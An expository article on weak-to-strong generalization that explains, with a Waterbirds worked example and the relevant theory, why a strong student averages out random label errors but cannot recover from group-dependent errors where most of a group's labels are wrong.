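# Random and group-dependent errors in weak labels: which ones a strong student corrects

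## What are weak labels, and how can their errors differ?

A machine-learning model that classifies things usually learns from labelled examples, such as a photograph labelled "landbird" or a film review marked positive or negative. The people or programs that label these examples make mistakes. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, reports that between 8.0% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets are wrong.

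In weak-to-strong training, a more capable model, the *strong student*, learns from labels provided by a less capable model or person, the *weak supervisor*. This reverses the traditional arrangement, in which a person labelled data for a less capable model. The student is pretrained, meaning that it has learned general patterns from a large body of text or images before it is trained on the task. A *weak label* is any label the weak supervisor produces, right or wrong; many papers call it a pseudolabel.

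In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) proposed this arrangement as an analogy for people supervising AI systems much more capable than themselves, a situation nobody could yet study directly. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), calls humans "weak supervisors" relative to such systems. In the experiments, a small model stands in for the human and a large model for the future system.

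### Training on weak labels and scoring the result

For their language tasks, Burns and colleagues took datasets with known true answers and split each one in half. They trained a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the true labels of one half. They then used it to label the other half, and trained a large pretrained model on only those weak labels. The weak labels were "soft", meaning they gave class probabilities, such as 0.8 for "true" and 0.2 for "false", instead of a single class.

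Finally, they tested the student on new examples and compared its answers with the true labels, not the supervisor's. This matters because a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly would match every weak label but be no more accurate than it. *Weak-to-strong generalization* means that the student becomes more accurate than the supervisor that labelled its training data.

To measure how much better, one needs to know how well the student could have done. So the experimenters also train a copy of the large model on true labels and call its accuracy the ceiling. The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is then

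PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

Suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time, the student trained on its labels 82%, and the ceiling model 90%. The student has closed 12 of the 20 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so the PGR is 0.6. A student as accurate as its supervisor scores 0, one as accurate as the ceiling model scores 1, and one less accurate than its supervisor has a negative score.

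In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had two people spend seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine AI agents, working together on the same problem for five days, found a method that scored 0.97. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, but a trial on a production model brought no statistically significant improvement. The same pair of models can evidently recover very different shares of the gap, depending on how the weak labels are used.

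PGR is computed from averages, though, so it doesn't show where the mistakes fall. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a class of linear students that a supervisor's accuracy does not determine how useful it is to the student. Burns and colleagues found that equally accurate sets of weak labels could produce very different students when their errors were of different kinds.

### Four kinds of label error

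Researchers usually describe label errors with a table of probabilities. For a task with K classes, T_ij(x) is the probability that an example x whose true class is i receives the label j. The label is correct when i = j. Kinds of error differ in what T can depend on.

In *symmetric label noise*, every example has the same probability ρ, the flip rate, of getting a wrong label, and each of the K − 1 wrong classes is equally likely. With ten classes and a flip rate of 18%, a picture of a truck has a 2% chance of being labeled a frog, and the same chance for each of the other eight wrong classes.

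People don't mislabel trucks that way. *Class-dependent* error lets the probabilities vary with the true class. In Song and colleagues' example, a dog is more likely to be mislabeled as a cat than as a fish. But the probabilities are the same for every dog, so a sharp photograph of a dog is as likely to be mislabeled as a blurred one.

With *instance-dependent* error, the probability of a wrong label depends on the input itself, not only on its true class. *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of handwritten eights, some of which look like sixes and will be misread more often than others. The paper treats class-dependent error as the special case in which every input has the same table of error probabilities. Symmetric noise is a special case of class-dependent error.

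*Group-dependent* error is a type of instance-dependent error in which the inputs fall into groups and the probability of a wrong label depends on the group. A supervisor that is wrong on 30% of night-time photographs and 2% of daytime ones makes group-dependent errors. The supervisor need not be wrong about every member of a group, or even most of them.

### Two supervisors, both 95% accurate

Waterbirds, a standard image dataset, illustrates the difference. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a landbird or a waterbird (such as a gull or mallard). According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training data appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land.

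The bird is the *core feature*, a property of the input that determines the true label in every group. The background is a *spurious feature*, a property that usually goes with the label but does not determine it. For example, a gull in front of a bamboo forest is still a waterbird. Images whose background agrees with the bird form the *majority group*, and the rest form the *minority group*. *SwordBench* (2026) reports 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water in the majority group, and 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land in the minority group. The minority group therefore has 240 of the 4,795 training images, or 5.0%.

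Round numbers make the arithmetic easier. Take 10,000 such images, 9,500 in the majority and 500 in the minority, with 95% of each type of bird on its usual background. Two supervisors label them. The random supervisor recognises birds, but each of its labels has a 5% chance of flipping for no reason connected with the picture. On average its labels come out like this:

| Random supervisor | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
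|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (9,500 images) | 9,025 | 475 | 95% |
| Minority (500 images) | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| All 10,000 images | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

The background supervisor ignores the bird. It answers "waterbird" whenever there is water behind the bird and "landbird" otherwise:

| Background supervisor | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (9,500 images) | 9,500 | 0 | 100% |
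| Minority (500 images) | 0 | 500 | 0% |
| All 10,000 images | 9,500 | 500 | 95% |

Both the random supervisor and the background supervisor call 5% of the landbirds waterbirds and 5% of the waterbirds landbirds, so they have the same overall accuracy and the same accuracy on each class. One has to sort the errors by background to see the difference. *Worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on whichever group a model handles worst, is 95% for the random supervisor and zero for the background supervisor.

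The errors also differ in how predictable they are. Anyone who sees the pictures and guesses the background rule can reproduce all 10,000 of the background supervisor's labels, including the 500 wrong ones. No one can predict from the pictures which labels the random supervisor got wrong.

The background supervisor is right exactly as often as the background agrees with the bird. On a collection split evenly between usual and unusual backgrounds, its accuracy would therefore drop from 95% to 50%, no better than chance, while the random supervisor's would stay at 95%. Because of this dependence, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, track two minority fractions: η_ℓ, the fraction in the labelled data that trained the supervisor, and η_u, the fraction in the unlabelled data that it labels for the student. In the bird example,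 η_u is 0.05.

Both supervisors are extreme cases. A third might mislabel 300 of the 500 minority images and 200 of the 9,500 majority images. It would also be 95% accurate, but its errors would still be strongly group-dependent, with an error rate of 60% on minority images and about 2% on majority images.

### Why real supervisors err by group

A labeller of limited ability can do well by relying on the background if the background gives the right answer 95% of the time. Telling a gull from other birds takes knowledge of bills, wings and plumage, while telling water from land takes very little. Liu and colleagues build this asymmetry into their theory by representing the core feature, which is rich and hard to learn, with many dimensions, and the feature that marks the group with few. They also assume that a weaker model entangles the two more heavily. They give the example of cows, which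 usually stand in pastures, and camels, which usually stand in deserts. A model that has learned the animals' natural habitats in pretraining can represent a "typical" background simply, while a model without that knowledge needs a more complicated representation. This is a plausible assumption of the theory, not a measurement.

Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary image network on Waterbirds until it fitted the training data perfectly. It reached 97.3% accuracy on average and 60.0% on its worst group. When they stopped training early, average accuracy fell only to 93.8%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 6.7%. The network with less training therefore behaved almost like a supervisor that labels images by background alone. Stronger networks have appeared since, but these results are still relevant because a weak supervisor is by definition the weaker model of the pair.

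People have reasons to take shortcuts, including time and money. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk to relabel the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures in ten classes. The base rate was three cents for ten images. Three workers labelled each image, and about 18% of the individual labels were wrong.

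The errors also differed among images of the same class. Wei and colleagues sorted the images of each true class into five clusters of similar-looking pictures and compared the labeling errors in each cluster. The five clusters of deer, for example, showed different patterns of mistakes, whereas errors that depended only on the class would have produced the same pattern in each, apart from chance variation. A statistical test against artificial class-dependent errors gave a p-value of 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶. That figure probably overstates the certainty, because the test pooled ten slightly altered versions of the same images as separate evidence, but the differences between clusters are also visible without a test.

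Chen and colleagues ran a neater test on Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing pictures in 14 classes with many wrong labels. Suppose that errors there depended only on the class. Then a network that learns from the noisy labels cannot foresee which individual pictures have wrong ones. Even if it recognised the true class of every new picture, the best it could do is guess whichever label most often goes with that class. Write w_p for the share of class p and M_pq for the probability that an item of class p gets the label q. The network's expected rate of disagreement with the noisy labels must then be at least

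1 − Σ_p w_p · max_q M_pq,

which for Clothing1M comes to 0.3817. Chen and colleagues trained a network on 500,000 of the pictures and checked it on the rest. It disagreed with only 16.05% of the noisy labels. The network had learned to predict many of the mistakes, and it could do so only if the mistakes depended on something in the pictures.

They calculate that a result like this would have a probability below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰ if errors depended on class alone. The exponent is unreliable because the calculation treats w and M as exactly known, when both are estimated from a subset with corrected labels. Still, estimation error is unlikely to explain a gap of 22 percentage points.

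The Clothing1M errors, however, came from an automatic procedure rather than from people. *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible* (2020) explains that the procedure used the text around each shopping picture, so ambiguous or badly described items were more likely to get a wrong label. The dataset is therefore a fair example of a weak labeller that relies on a cue that usually works. The evidence about people comes from the CIFAR-10 workers. Both tests show only that errors depend on the input. The Waterbirds figures are more direct evidence that errors can concentrate in a minority group with a misleading background.

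Language models used as weak supervisors also make systematic errors. Burns and colleagues describe the errors in their weak labels as instance-dependent, and as a bias that comes from the weak model's lack of capability. *Trust Functions* (2026) introduced small networks that predict whether a weak label is correct from the supervisor's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing an input. If the errors were symmetric noise, no such predictor could beat a constant guess. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, one method the AI agents found also estimates a separate error rate for each example, using features such as the supervisor's confidence. It reached a PGR of 0.78.

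People supervising a much more capable system may make different types of errors from those of today's weak models. Burns and colleagues list this among the weaknesses of their analogy between the two, and say that human errors may be easier for future models to imitate.

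## Why do random label errors largely average out?

Suppose the random supervisor from the bird example labelled one photograph of a gull a thousand times, with an independent 5% chance of error each time. About 950 of the labels would be "waterbird", so the most common label would be correct. The training data rarely include the same photograph twice, but they include many similar ones, and a student can pool their labels in much the same way.

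### The binary case

Write p(x) for the probability that a picture x shows a waterbird. It is 1 for a sharp photograph of a gull and somewhere in between for a blurred shape. The supervisor flips each label with probability ρ. A weak label can then read "waterbird" in two ways: the supervisor left the label of a waterbird alone, or it flipped the label of a landbird. Adding the two gives the noisy class probability

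p̃(x) = (1 − ρ) p(x) + ρ (1 − p(x)).

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, prove a more general formula, in which the flip probability may vary from input to input. With a single ρ, one can subtract 1/2 from both sides and collect terms:

p̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2ρ)(p(x) − 1/2).

The noise shrinks every probability's distance from 1/2 by the same factor, 1 − 2ρ. This factor is positive when ρ is below 1/2, so a picture that was more likely to be a waterbird than a landbird is still more likely to be labelled one. For example, if p(x) = 0.9 and ρ = 0.3, then p̃(x) = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.66, and "waterbird" is still the better guess. At ρ = 0.5 the labels are random, and above that the more common label is the wrong one.

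So a student that learned the noisy probabilities exactly, and always chose the more probable class, would make the same choices as one that learned from true labels, and its PGR would be 1. If all the photographs are clear and ρ is 0.3, the supervisor is right 70% of the time and this student is right 100% of the time, even though it disagrees with 30% of the labels in its training data.

Random label errors distort the student's confidence more than its predicted labels. When ρ = 0.3, the noisy probability always lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Menon and colleagues showed that a threshold t on the true probability corresponds to t + ρ(1 − 2t) on the noisy one. A user who wants to act only when the true probability exceeds 0.9 therefore needs a threshold of 0.66 on the noisy probability. The user must know ρ to set any threshold except 1/2, which is the same for both probabilities.

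### More than two classes

With K classes and the wrong labels spread evenly, the noisy probability of class k is

p̃_k(x) = ρ/(K − 1) + (1 − ρK/(K − 1)) p_k(x).

The first term is the same for every class, so the classes keep their order as long as the bracket is positive, which means ρ < (K − 1)/K. This limit is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. With ten classes and a flip rate of 80%, the right label is still the most common, because it appears 20% of the time and each of the nine wrong labels appears only 8.9% of the time.

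*Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that a network can reach the lowest achievable error at any flip rate below this limit, without correcting for the noise. The proof requires the network's estimates of the noisy probabilities to converge on the correct values as the training set grows without bound, so the guarantee doesn't extend to finite training sets. It does cover much higher flip rates than an earlier guarantee, which stopped at 1/(4(K − 1)), or 2.8% for ten classes.

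They also trained small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, on two ten-class datasets, MNIST (60,000 handwritten digits for training) and CIFAR-10. They tried 14 flip rates from 0 to 100%. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images fell very slowly until the flip rate neared 90%.

In a second experiment, every wrong label was the next class in the list, so a mislabeled "3" was always labeled "4". The networks now broke down at a flip rate of around 50%, because past that point the wrong label outnumbers the right one. At a flip rate of 55%, for example, the right label has 45% of the total. Symmetric noise splits the other 55% among the rivals, about 6% each, whereas here a single rival gets all of it.

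### The price in data

The argument so far assumes unlimited labels. With a finite number, noise makes the right answer harder to tell from chance. Suppose a student estimates p̃(x) by averaging n labels on similar pictures. Label noise multiplies the distance between p̃(x) and 1/2 by 1 − 2ρ, while the random error of the average is proportional to 1/√n. To shrink the random error by the same factor as the distance, the student needs 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many labels.

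For ρ = 0.3 the factor is 1/0.4² = 6.25. It takes about 62,500 weak labels to do the work of 10,000 true ones. The cost rises steeply near the limit:

| Flip rate ρ | 1 − 2ρ | Data needed, relative to true labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.90 | 1.2 times |
| 20% | 0.60 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 0.40 | 6.25 times |
| 40% | 0.20 | 25 times |
| 45% | 0.10 | 100 times |
| 49% | 0.02 | 2,500 times |

This exchange rate is rough, because one true label is enough for a photograph so clear that true labels never vary. But the same factor appears in the formal theory. Angluin and Laird introduced the model of independent random label errors in 1988 and bounded the number of examples needed to learn under it. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* shows that about d/(ε(1/2 − ρ)²) examples suffice, where ε is the acceptable error and d measures how flexible the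 set of candidate rules is.

In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) derive the same factor in both an upper and a lower bound. For a student that ignores the noise, they show that the error above the achievable minimum is at most proportional to (1/κ)√(V/n). Here V is again a measure of flexibility, and κ, their "relative signal strength", equals 1 − 2ρ for symmetric binary noise. Their lower bound shrinks no faster as κ and n grow, so in the worst case no method that sees only the noisy labels can improve on this dependence.

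### How far networks can go

The classic demonstration is *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (Rolnick, Veit and colleagues, 2017), which kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added α randomly labelled ones for each. At α = 100, the highest level tested on MNIST, about 11 labels in 101 were correct, compared with 10.1 by chance. That is a flip rate of 89.1%, just below the 90% at which labels are entirely random. A four-layer convolutional network trained on this data still classified 91% of the test digits correctly.

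On CIFAR-10, a 101-layer network reached 85% accuracy when trained with ten random labels for every clean one, which made about 82% of the labels wrong. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an 18-layer network trained with five random labels for every clean one had the right class among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

Rolnick and colleagues attribute the results to averaging, since each training step averages the changes computed from a batch of examples. Changes from random labels point in scattered directions and roughly cancel, while changes from correct labels add up because correct labels are slightly more common than any one kind of wrong label. In support of this explanation, they found that larger batches made the networks more tolerant of noise. When they replaced the noisy labels with their exact average effect, as if the batch were infinite, accuracy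 did not fall as noise increased.

Their data requirements also fit the square law fairly well. With α random labels per clean one, the network needed 2,000 clean labels to reach 90% on MNIST at α = 10, and 10,000 at α = 50. Including the random labels, the totals were 22,000 and 510,000, a 23-fold increase. The bracket in the K-class formula equals 1/(1 + α) here, so the square law predicts an increase of (51/11)², or about 21-fold.

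These results do not carry over directly to weak supervisors, because Rolnick and colleagues added noise without removing any correct labels. When a supervisor labels a fixed set of images, each additional error replaces a correct label, so the student gets fewer correct labels as well as more wrong ones.

The stronger architectures were more robust to random label errors. At α = 100 on MNIST, the convolutional network reached 91% accuracy, while a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, reached about 40%. That is encouraging for strong students, although "stronger" here meant a better design, and none of these students had any pretraining.

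### Pretrained students

Szczeinca, Pellegrino and Fieguth (2025), in *Pre-Train To Gain*, did use a fixed training set, and varied the pretraining. They trained the same 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 from three starting points: random weights, weights from ImageNet, and weights from self-supervised training on the CIFAR-10 images themselves. In that last kind of training the network learns, without labels, to recognise altered versions of one image as the same image. All three then had ten passes over the noisy labels. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

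| Flip rate | Random start | ImageNet start | Self-supervised start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83.3 | 89.4 | 88.6 |
| 20% | 80.4 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| 40% | 73.0 | 81.9 | 82.8 |
| 60% | 59.5 | 74.0 | 77.5 |
| 80% | 27.3 | 33.7 | 57.2 |

In the 60% row, a supervisor that made these errors would be right 40% of the time, and the self-supervised student reaches 77.5%. With its own result on true labels as the ceiling, its PGR is 0.77, compared with 0.45 for the student with a random start. A plausible reason is that pretraining has already sorted the images into groups that look alike, so the noisy labels are needed only to match names to groups. But at 80%, ImageNet pretraining improved on the random start by only about six points, and even the best of the three students lost 31 points, although that flip rate is still ten points below the theoretical limit.

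Results for language models are less regular. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning (2026)* trained three older pretrained models to classify reviews as positive or negative from partly flipped labels. With 20% flips, all three scored between 90% and 92%, compared with 91% to 94% on clean labels. At 40%, Llama-2-7B, the largest of the three, still scored 85.1%, GPT-2 scored 75.5%, and Qwen2-0.5B dropped to 57.7%, slightly below the 60% accuracy of the labels themselves. Llama-2 scored higher with 30% flips (95.1%) than with none (94.1%), so chance evidently affects the scores a good deal, and the ranking of the models doesn't mean much. But the losses were mild at 20% and large at 40%, which is about what one would expect given that 40% flips require 25 times as much data.

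### When the student memorizes the errors

The averaging argument assumes that the student's answer for a picture reflects the labels of many similar pictures. But a large network can also fit each label individually, including the wrong ones. *ChronoSelect (2025)* recounts early experiments showing that networks can memorize an entire dataset with random labels, and later ones showing that they usually first learn the simple patterns shared by correctly labelled examples. The risk of fitting wrong labels therefore tends to grow as training continues.

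*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows how much accuracy a pretrained student can lose when it memorizes random label errors. They trained a vision transformer, pretrained on ImageNet, on CIFAR-10 labels with symmetric noise. With clean labels, the model scored 98.4%. With 60% noise, 58.4% of the labels they checked were wrong. After two passes over the data, the model disagreed with 61.0% of the checked labels, close to the rate for a student that ignored every error. After 40 passes, it disagreed with only 1.9%. It had memorized nearly all the errors, and its accuracy on new images was 48.1%. With 20% noise, its accuracy after 40 passes was 90.6%.

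The labels still contained the information needed to train a more accurate model. Li and colleagues picked out suspicious labels using the fitted model's gradients, which show how each training example would change the network's weights. They removed those examples, 56% of the training set, and trained again from the same starting point. Accuracy on new images rose from 48.1% to 94.7%. Removing the same number of examples at random gave 49.9%.

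A gentler remedy is to penalize memorization. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks (2026)*, such a penalty lowered a vision transformer's accuracy on the wrongly labelled part of its ImageNet training data while leaving its accuracy on the correctly labelled part high. Accuracy on new images peaked at a penalty strength where this effect was especially clear. Stopping training early is simpler, and with symmetric noise it requires no true labels. In a binary task, a student with accuracy a agrees with a held-out weak label with probability ρ + (1 − 2ρ)a. This rises with a, so the checkpoint that agrees most with held-out weak labels is also the most accurate, apart from chance.

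Early stopping relies on the student learning the pattern before the errors, and that order can reverse. In the arithmetic tasks of *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence (2026)*, models memorized wrong labels faster than right ones. They fitted all their training labels early, but accuracy on new problems improved substantially only later, so early stopping would have missed that improvement. Memorizing errors also doesn't always do much harm. In *Reason to Rote (2025)*, language models that memorized wrong answers to four-digit additions still computed the correct intermediate results, and in many cases their general ability to add suffered little.

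### When the model is too simple

A student can also fail without memorizing anything, even with unlimited data. Long and Servedio (2009) proved this in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, using a case small enough to work through by hand. Each input has two coordinates, and the student chooses only two weights, w₁ and w₂. It answers "positive" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. The four examples are all truly positive: one at (1, 0), two at (γ, −γ) and one at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number. The rule "look at x₁ only" gets all four right.

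Now suppose that each label is flipped with probability ρ and that the student minimizes a convex loss, a penalty that grows at least steadily as a wrong answer becomes more confident. Nearly all standard training objectives for such models are of this kind, including the one for logistic regression. A large w₁ makes the student very confident about the example at (1, 0), which produces a large loss whenever that label is flipped, so w₁ stays modest. The three examples near the origin then get scores close to zero, and only w₂ can raise any of them without adding to the loss at (1, 0). The example at (γ, 5γ) has the largest second coordinate, so it pulls w₂ up, which pushes the scores of the two examples at (γ, −γ) below zero.

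With logistic loss, ρ = 0.3 and γ = 0.05, the best weights are about 0.97 and 1.70. The two examples at (0.05, −0.05) each score about −0.04, so the student is wrong on half of the examples. Long and Servedio prove that for every convex loss of this type, and every flip rate between 0 and 1/2, some γ produces the same failure. Stopping early does not help, and limiting the size of the weights still allows error rates arbitrarily close to one half.

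Symmetric noise never changes which class is more probable, but the derivation also assumed that the student can represent the noisy probabilities, and here it cannot. The noisy probability of "positive" is 1 − ρ for all four examples, so the student should be equally, and modestly, confident about each, which is impossible with only two weights. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, accordingly attribute the failure to the choice of linear models, not to the loss or the algorithm.

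This matters for weak-to-strong training because experimenters sometimes keep a pretrained network fixed and train only a linear layer on top of it. The theorem shows that such a student can fail, but not that it usually does. Zhu and colleagues trained this kind of student on CIFAR images with human labelling errors, without adjusting for the errors, and got the best results then known on that benchmark.

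### Small groups have fewer labels to average

Random errors occur at the same rate in every group but harm some groups more than others. Suppose a student assigns a class to each group of similar pictures by a majority vote among their labels, breaking ties with a coin toss. Suppose also that the majority group has 400 labels and the minority group has 20, roughly the 95-to-5 split of Waterbirds, and that ρ is 0.3.

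The probability that the vote is wrong is about 3.3% with 20 labels and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ with 400. Practically all of the remaining risk therefore falls on the smaller group, even though the supervisor was equally accurate on both.

Separate votes for each group are a pessimistic model of a student. Gulls have the same bill and wings on land and on water, so a student that has learned to recognise them by these features can use labels from both groups at once. Even with separate votes, increasing the number of minority labels from 20 to 40 reduces the chance of a wrong vote to 0.4%, and increasing it to 56, the number of waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set, reduces it to about 0.1%.

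## When do errors on a group become impossible to correct from the labels alone?

A student can average out errors only where the right label is the most common one among similar pictures. A supervisor's error rate may differ between groups, so its labels can meet this condition for the majority but not the minority, even if 95% of them are right overall. Zhu and colleagues worked out how much such a failure reduces accuracy.

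### Relative signal strength

Their main quantity, the *relative signal strength*, compares the lead of the right class in the weak labels with its lead in the true ones. With two classes, its value at an input x is

(p̃(x) − 1/2) / (p(x) − 1/2), or zero if this ratio is negative.

Under symmetric noise the ratio equals 1 − 2ρ for every input, but here it can vary from input to input. For a clear photograph of a waterbird, p(x) = 1. If 30% of the labels on such pictures are wrong, then p̃(x) = 0.7 and the strength is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If 60% are wrong, the ratio is −0.2 and the strength is zero. The strength is zero wherever the wrong class is the more common label, whether 51% or all of the labels there are wrong.

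With more than two classes, one calculates the same ratio against each rival class, and the smallest is the strength. Zhu and colleagues give the example of an input that certainly belongs to the second of three classes and gets the three labels with probabilities 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The right label leads its closest rival by 0.3, while error-free labels would give it a lead of 1, so the strength is 0.3. The right label therefore needs only to be more common than each wrong one, which requires a probability above one half only when there are two classes.

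### A floor and a ceiling on the student's error

Choose a cut-off κ above zero, and let ε be the largest share of inputs on which the strength may be κ or less. Zhu and colleagues prove that, for every training method, some problem of this kind pushes the student's expected error above the achievable minimum by at least

(K − 1)/K · ε + a term proportional to (1/κ)√(1/n),

where K is the number of classes and n the number of weak labels. The second term shrinks as labels accumulate, but the first does not.

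To prove the first term, suppose an input makes up a share ε of the data and always gets the label "1". Its true class could be any of the K classes, and the student can't tell which from the label, since it would be "1" in every case. Any answer the student gives is right in one case out of K. Its average error on this input over the K cases is therefore (K − 1)/K, and in at least one case its error is at least that large.

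If a student ignores the noise and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest weak labels, the guarantee described earlier also gains an ε. The student's error exceeds the minimum by at most ε plus the term proportional to (1/κ)√(V/n), apart from a logarithmic factor. Where the strength is above κ, a mistake that lowers the student's true accuracy by some amount also lowers its agreement with the weak labels by at least κ times that amount, so a student close to the best possible agreement can't be far from the best possible accuracy. To bound the error on the other inputs, we can assume that the student is always wrong, which adds ε.

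With two classes, then, the unavoidable loss is between ε/2 and ε. A student that could identify the inputs with no signal could guess at random on them and be right half the time, which would limit the loss to ε/2. Otherwise, it follows the most common label and can lose up to ε.

The guarantee assumes that the student can represent the rule "always give the most common weak label". The two-weight student in Long and Servedio's example could not, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

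### The bird example on either side of one half

One of the supervisors described earlier mislabelled 300 of the 500 minority images and 200 of the 9,500 majority images. Compare it with one that mislabels only 200 minority images and is otherwise the same. Suppose errors within each group are random, so nothing in an image except its group helps to predict them. Suppose also that the student has unlimited data, learns each group separately and would be perfect if trained on true labels.

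| | 40% of minority labels wrong | 60% of minority labels wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's overall accuracy | 96% | 95% |
| Signal strength on the majority | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Signal strength on the minority | 0.2 | 0 |
| Student's minority accuracy | 100% | 0% |
| Student's overall accuracy | 100% | 95% |
| PGR | 1 | 0 |

One student recovers the entire performance gap and the other recovers none of it, although their supervisors differ in average accuracy by only one percentage point.

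With limited data the change is more gradual. Suppose the student again decides the class of waterbirds on land by a majority vote. The probability that it settles on the wrong class is:

| Labels in the vote | 40% wrong | 60% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19% | 81% |
| 100 | 2.2% | 97.8% |
| 500 | 0.0003% | 99.9997% |

When most of a group's labels are wrong, collecting more of them makes the student more likely to learn the wrong answer. With 20 labels, it still has a 19% chance of learning the right one by luck.

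Picking the checkpoint that agrees most with held-out weak labels works under symmetric noise, but doing so on a group where 60% of the labels are wrong selects the least accurate student. A student with accuracy a on the group agrees with a share 0.6 − 0.2a of the labels, so agreement falls from 60% for a student that is wrong about every bird to 40% for a perfect one.

Unequal error rates do less damage when every group's rate is below one half. Menon and colleagues proved that if each input's flip probability is the same for both classes and always below one half, the most accurate classifier is the same for weak and true labels. A student's excess error on true labels is then at most 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times its excess error on weak labels, where ρ_max is the highest flip probability of any input. If the worst group has 40% errors, that factor is 5.

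Error rates that differ between groups cause trouble for anyone who needs to know more than the most likely class. Suppose a user wants to act only when the true probability exceeds 0.9. Under Menon and colleagues' formula, the threshold on the weak-label probability should be about 0.88 for the majority and 0.58 for the minority. A user who applied 0.88 to both groups would never act on a minority picture, because its weak-label probability can't rise above 0.6.

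The requirement that flips be equally likely in both directions matters for ambiguous pictures. Suppose a blurred bird is a landbird with probability 0.55, and the supervisor misreads 20% of such landbirds but none of the waterbirds. The label "landbird" then appears with probability 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44, so "waterbird" becomes the more common label even though only 11% of the labels are wrong. Zhu and colleagues prove more generally that the best answer stays the same for every possible p(x) only when the errors at each input are spread evenly over the wrong classes and occur at a rate below (K − 1)/K. The error rate may still vary from one input to another.

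### Two explanations for the same labels

Suppose a supervisor labels 60% of waterbirds photographed on land as "landbird" and the other 40% as "waterbird". A student that sees only the pictures and labels cannot tell whether the birds are waterbirds and 60% of the labels are wrong, or the birds are landbirds and 40% of the labels are wrong. Both explanations predict the same labels in the same proportions, so collecting more labels does not help. Whichever answer the student gives is right under one explanation and wrong under the other.

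The ambiguity is there even when only 40% of the labels are wrong. The student gets that group right because it follows the most common label and the most common label is correct, but the labels themselves do not show that it is correct. Someone has to assume it. (For the same reason, if two supervisors disagree about a group, their labels alone can't settle which of them is the better teacher.)

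The floor of (K − 1)/K · ε is a worst-case result, however. It holds for the least favourable of the worlds that fit the labels, and Zhu and colleagues state it for students that make no further assumptions. A pretrained student may have grounds to prefer one world to another. If it already represents gulls on sand and gulls on the sea as the same kind of object, it may treat a world in which they belong to different classes as unlikely. It could then classify the group correctly even if most of its labels are wrong. The theorem allows this because it rules out only a guarantee that holds in every world.

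Many weak supervisors are trained models that always give the same picture the same label. When each picture is considered separately, every mistake of such a supervisor has zero signal strength, so ε is its error rate. The theorem then guarantees only that the student will do about as well as the supervisor. Students in weak-to-strong experiments often do better, which is another reason not to read the theorem as a forecast. These students must be using something that the theorem leaves out. They probably treat similar pictures alike and can't, or at least don't, reproduce each individual mistake. The bird calculation assumed this within each group.

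Whether a group's errors can be corrected therefore depends on what the student can tell apart and on its prior. If the student can't separate waterbirds on land from waterbirds on water, it pools their labels, and the majority's labels outweigh the minority's errors. If it separates them easily and its prior doesn't favor grouping them together, the threshold of one half applies to the minority alone.

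### How often do human labels cross the threshold?

Zhu and colleagues studied this question using CIFAR-10N, the human labels that Wei and colleagues collected for CIFAR-10. Its hardest version, "Worst", uses a wrong label for every image that at least one of three workers mislabelled, so 40.21% of its labels are wrong.

The student was a linear classifier on the fixed features of DINOv2, a large image network pretrained without labels. It scored 99.25% on new images when trained with true labels and 95.71% when trained with the "Worst" labels. If the labels' 59.79% accuracy is treated as the supervisor's, the PGR is 0.91. ProMix, a specialised method for noisy labels, scored slightly higher on the "Worst" labels, at 96.34%, but the linear classifier scored higher on the other five sets of human labels in the comparison.

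The same classifier scored 99.10% when 40% of the labels were wrong at random. Symmetric noise lowered its score by 0.15 points, and human errors at nearly the same rate lowered it by 3.5. To find out how many images had no signal, Zhu and colleagues trained one linear classifier on true labels and another on human labels, and treated their outputs as estimates of p(x) and p̃(x). They conjecture that at most 4% of images have a signal strength of zero.

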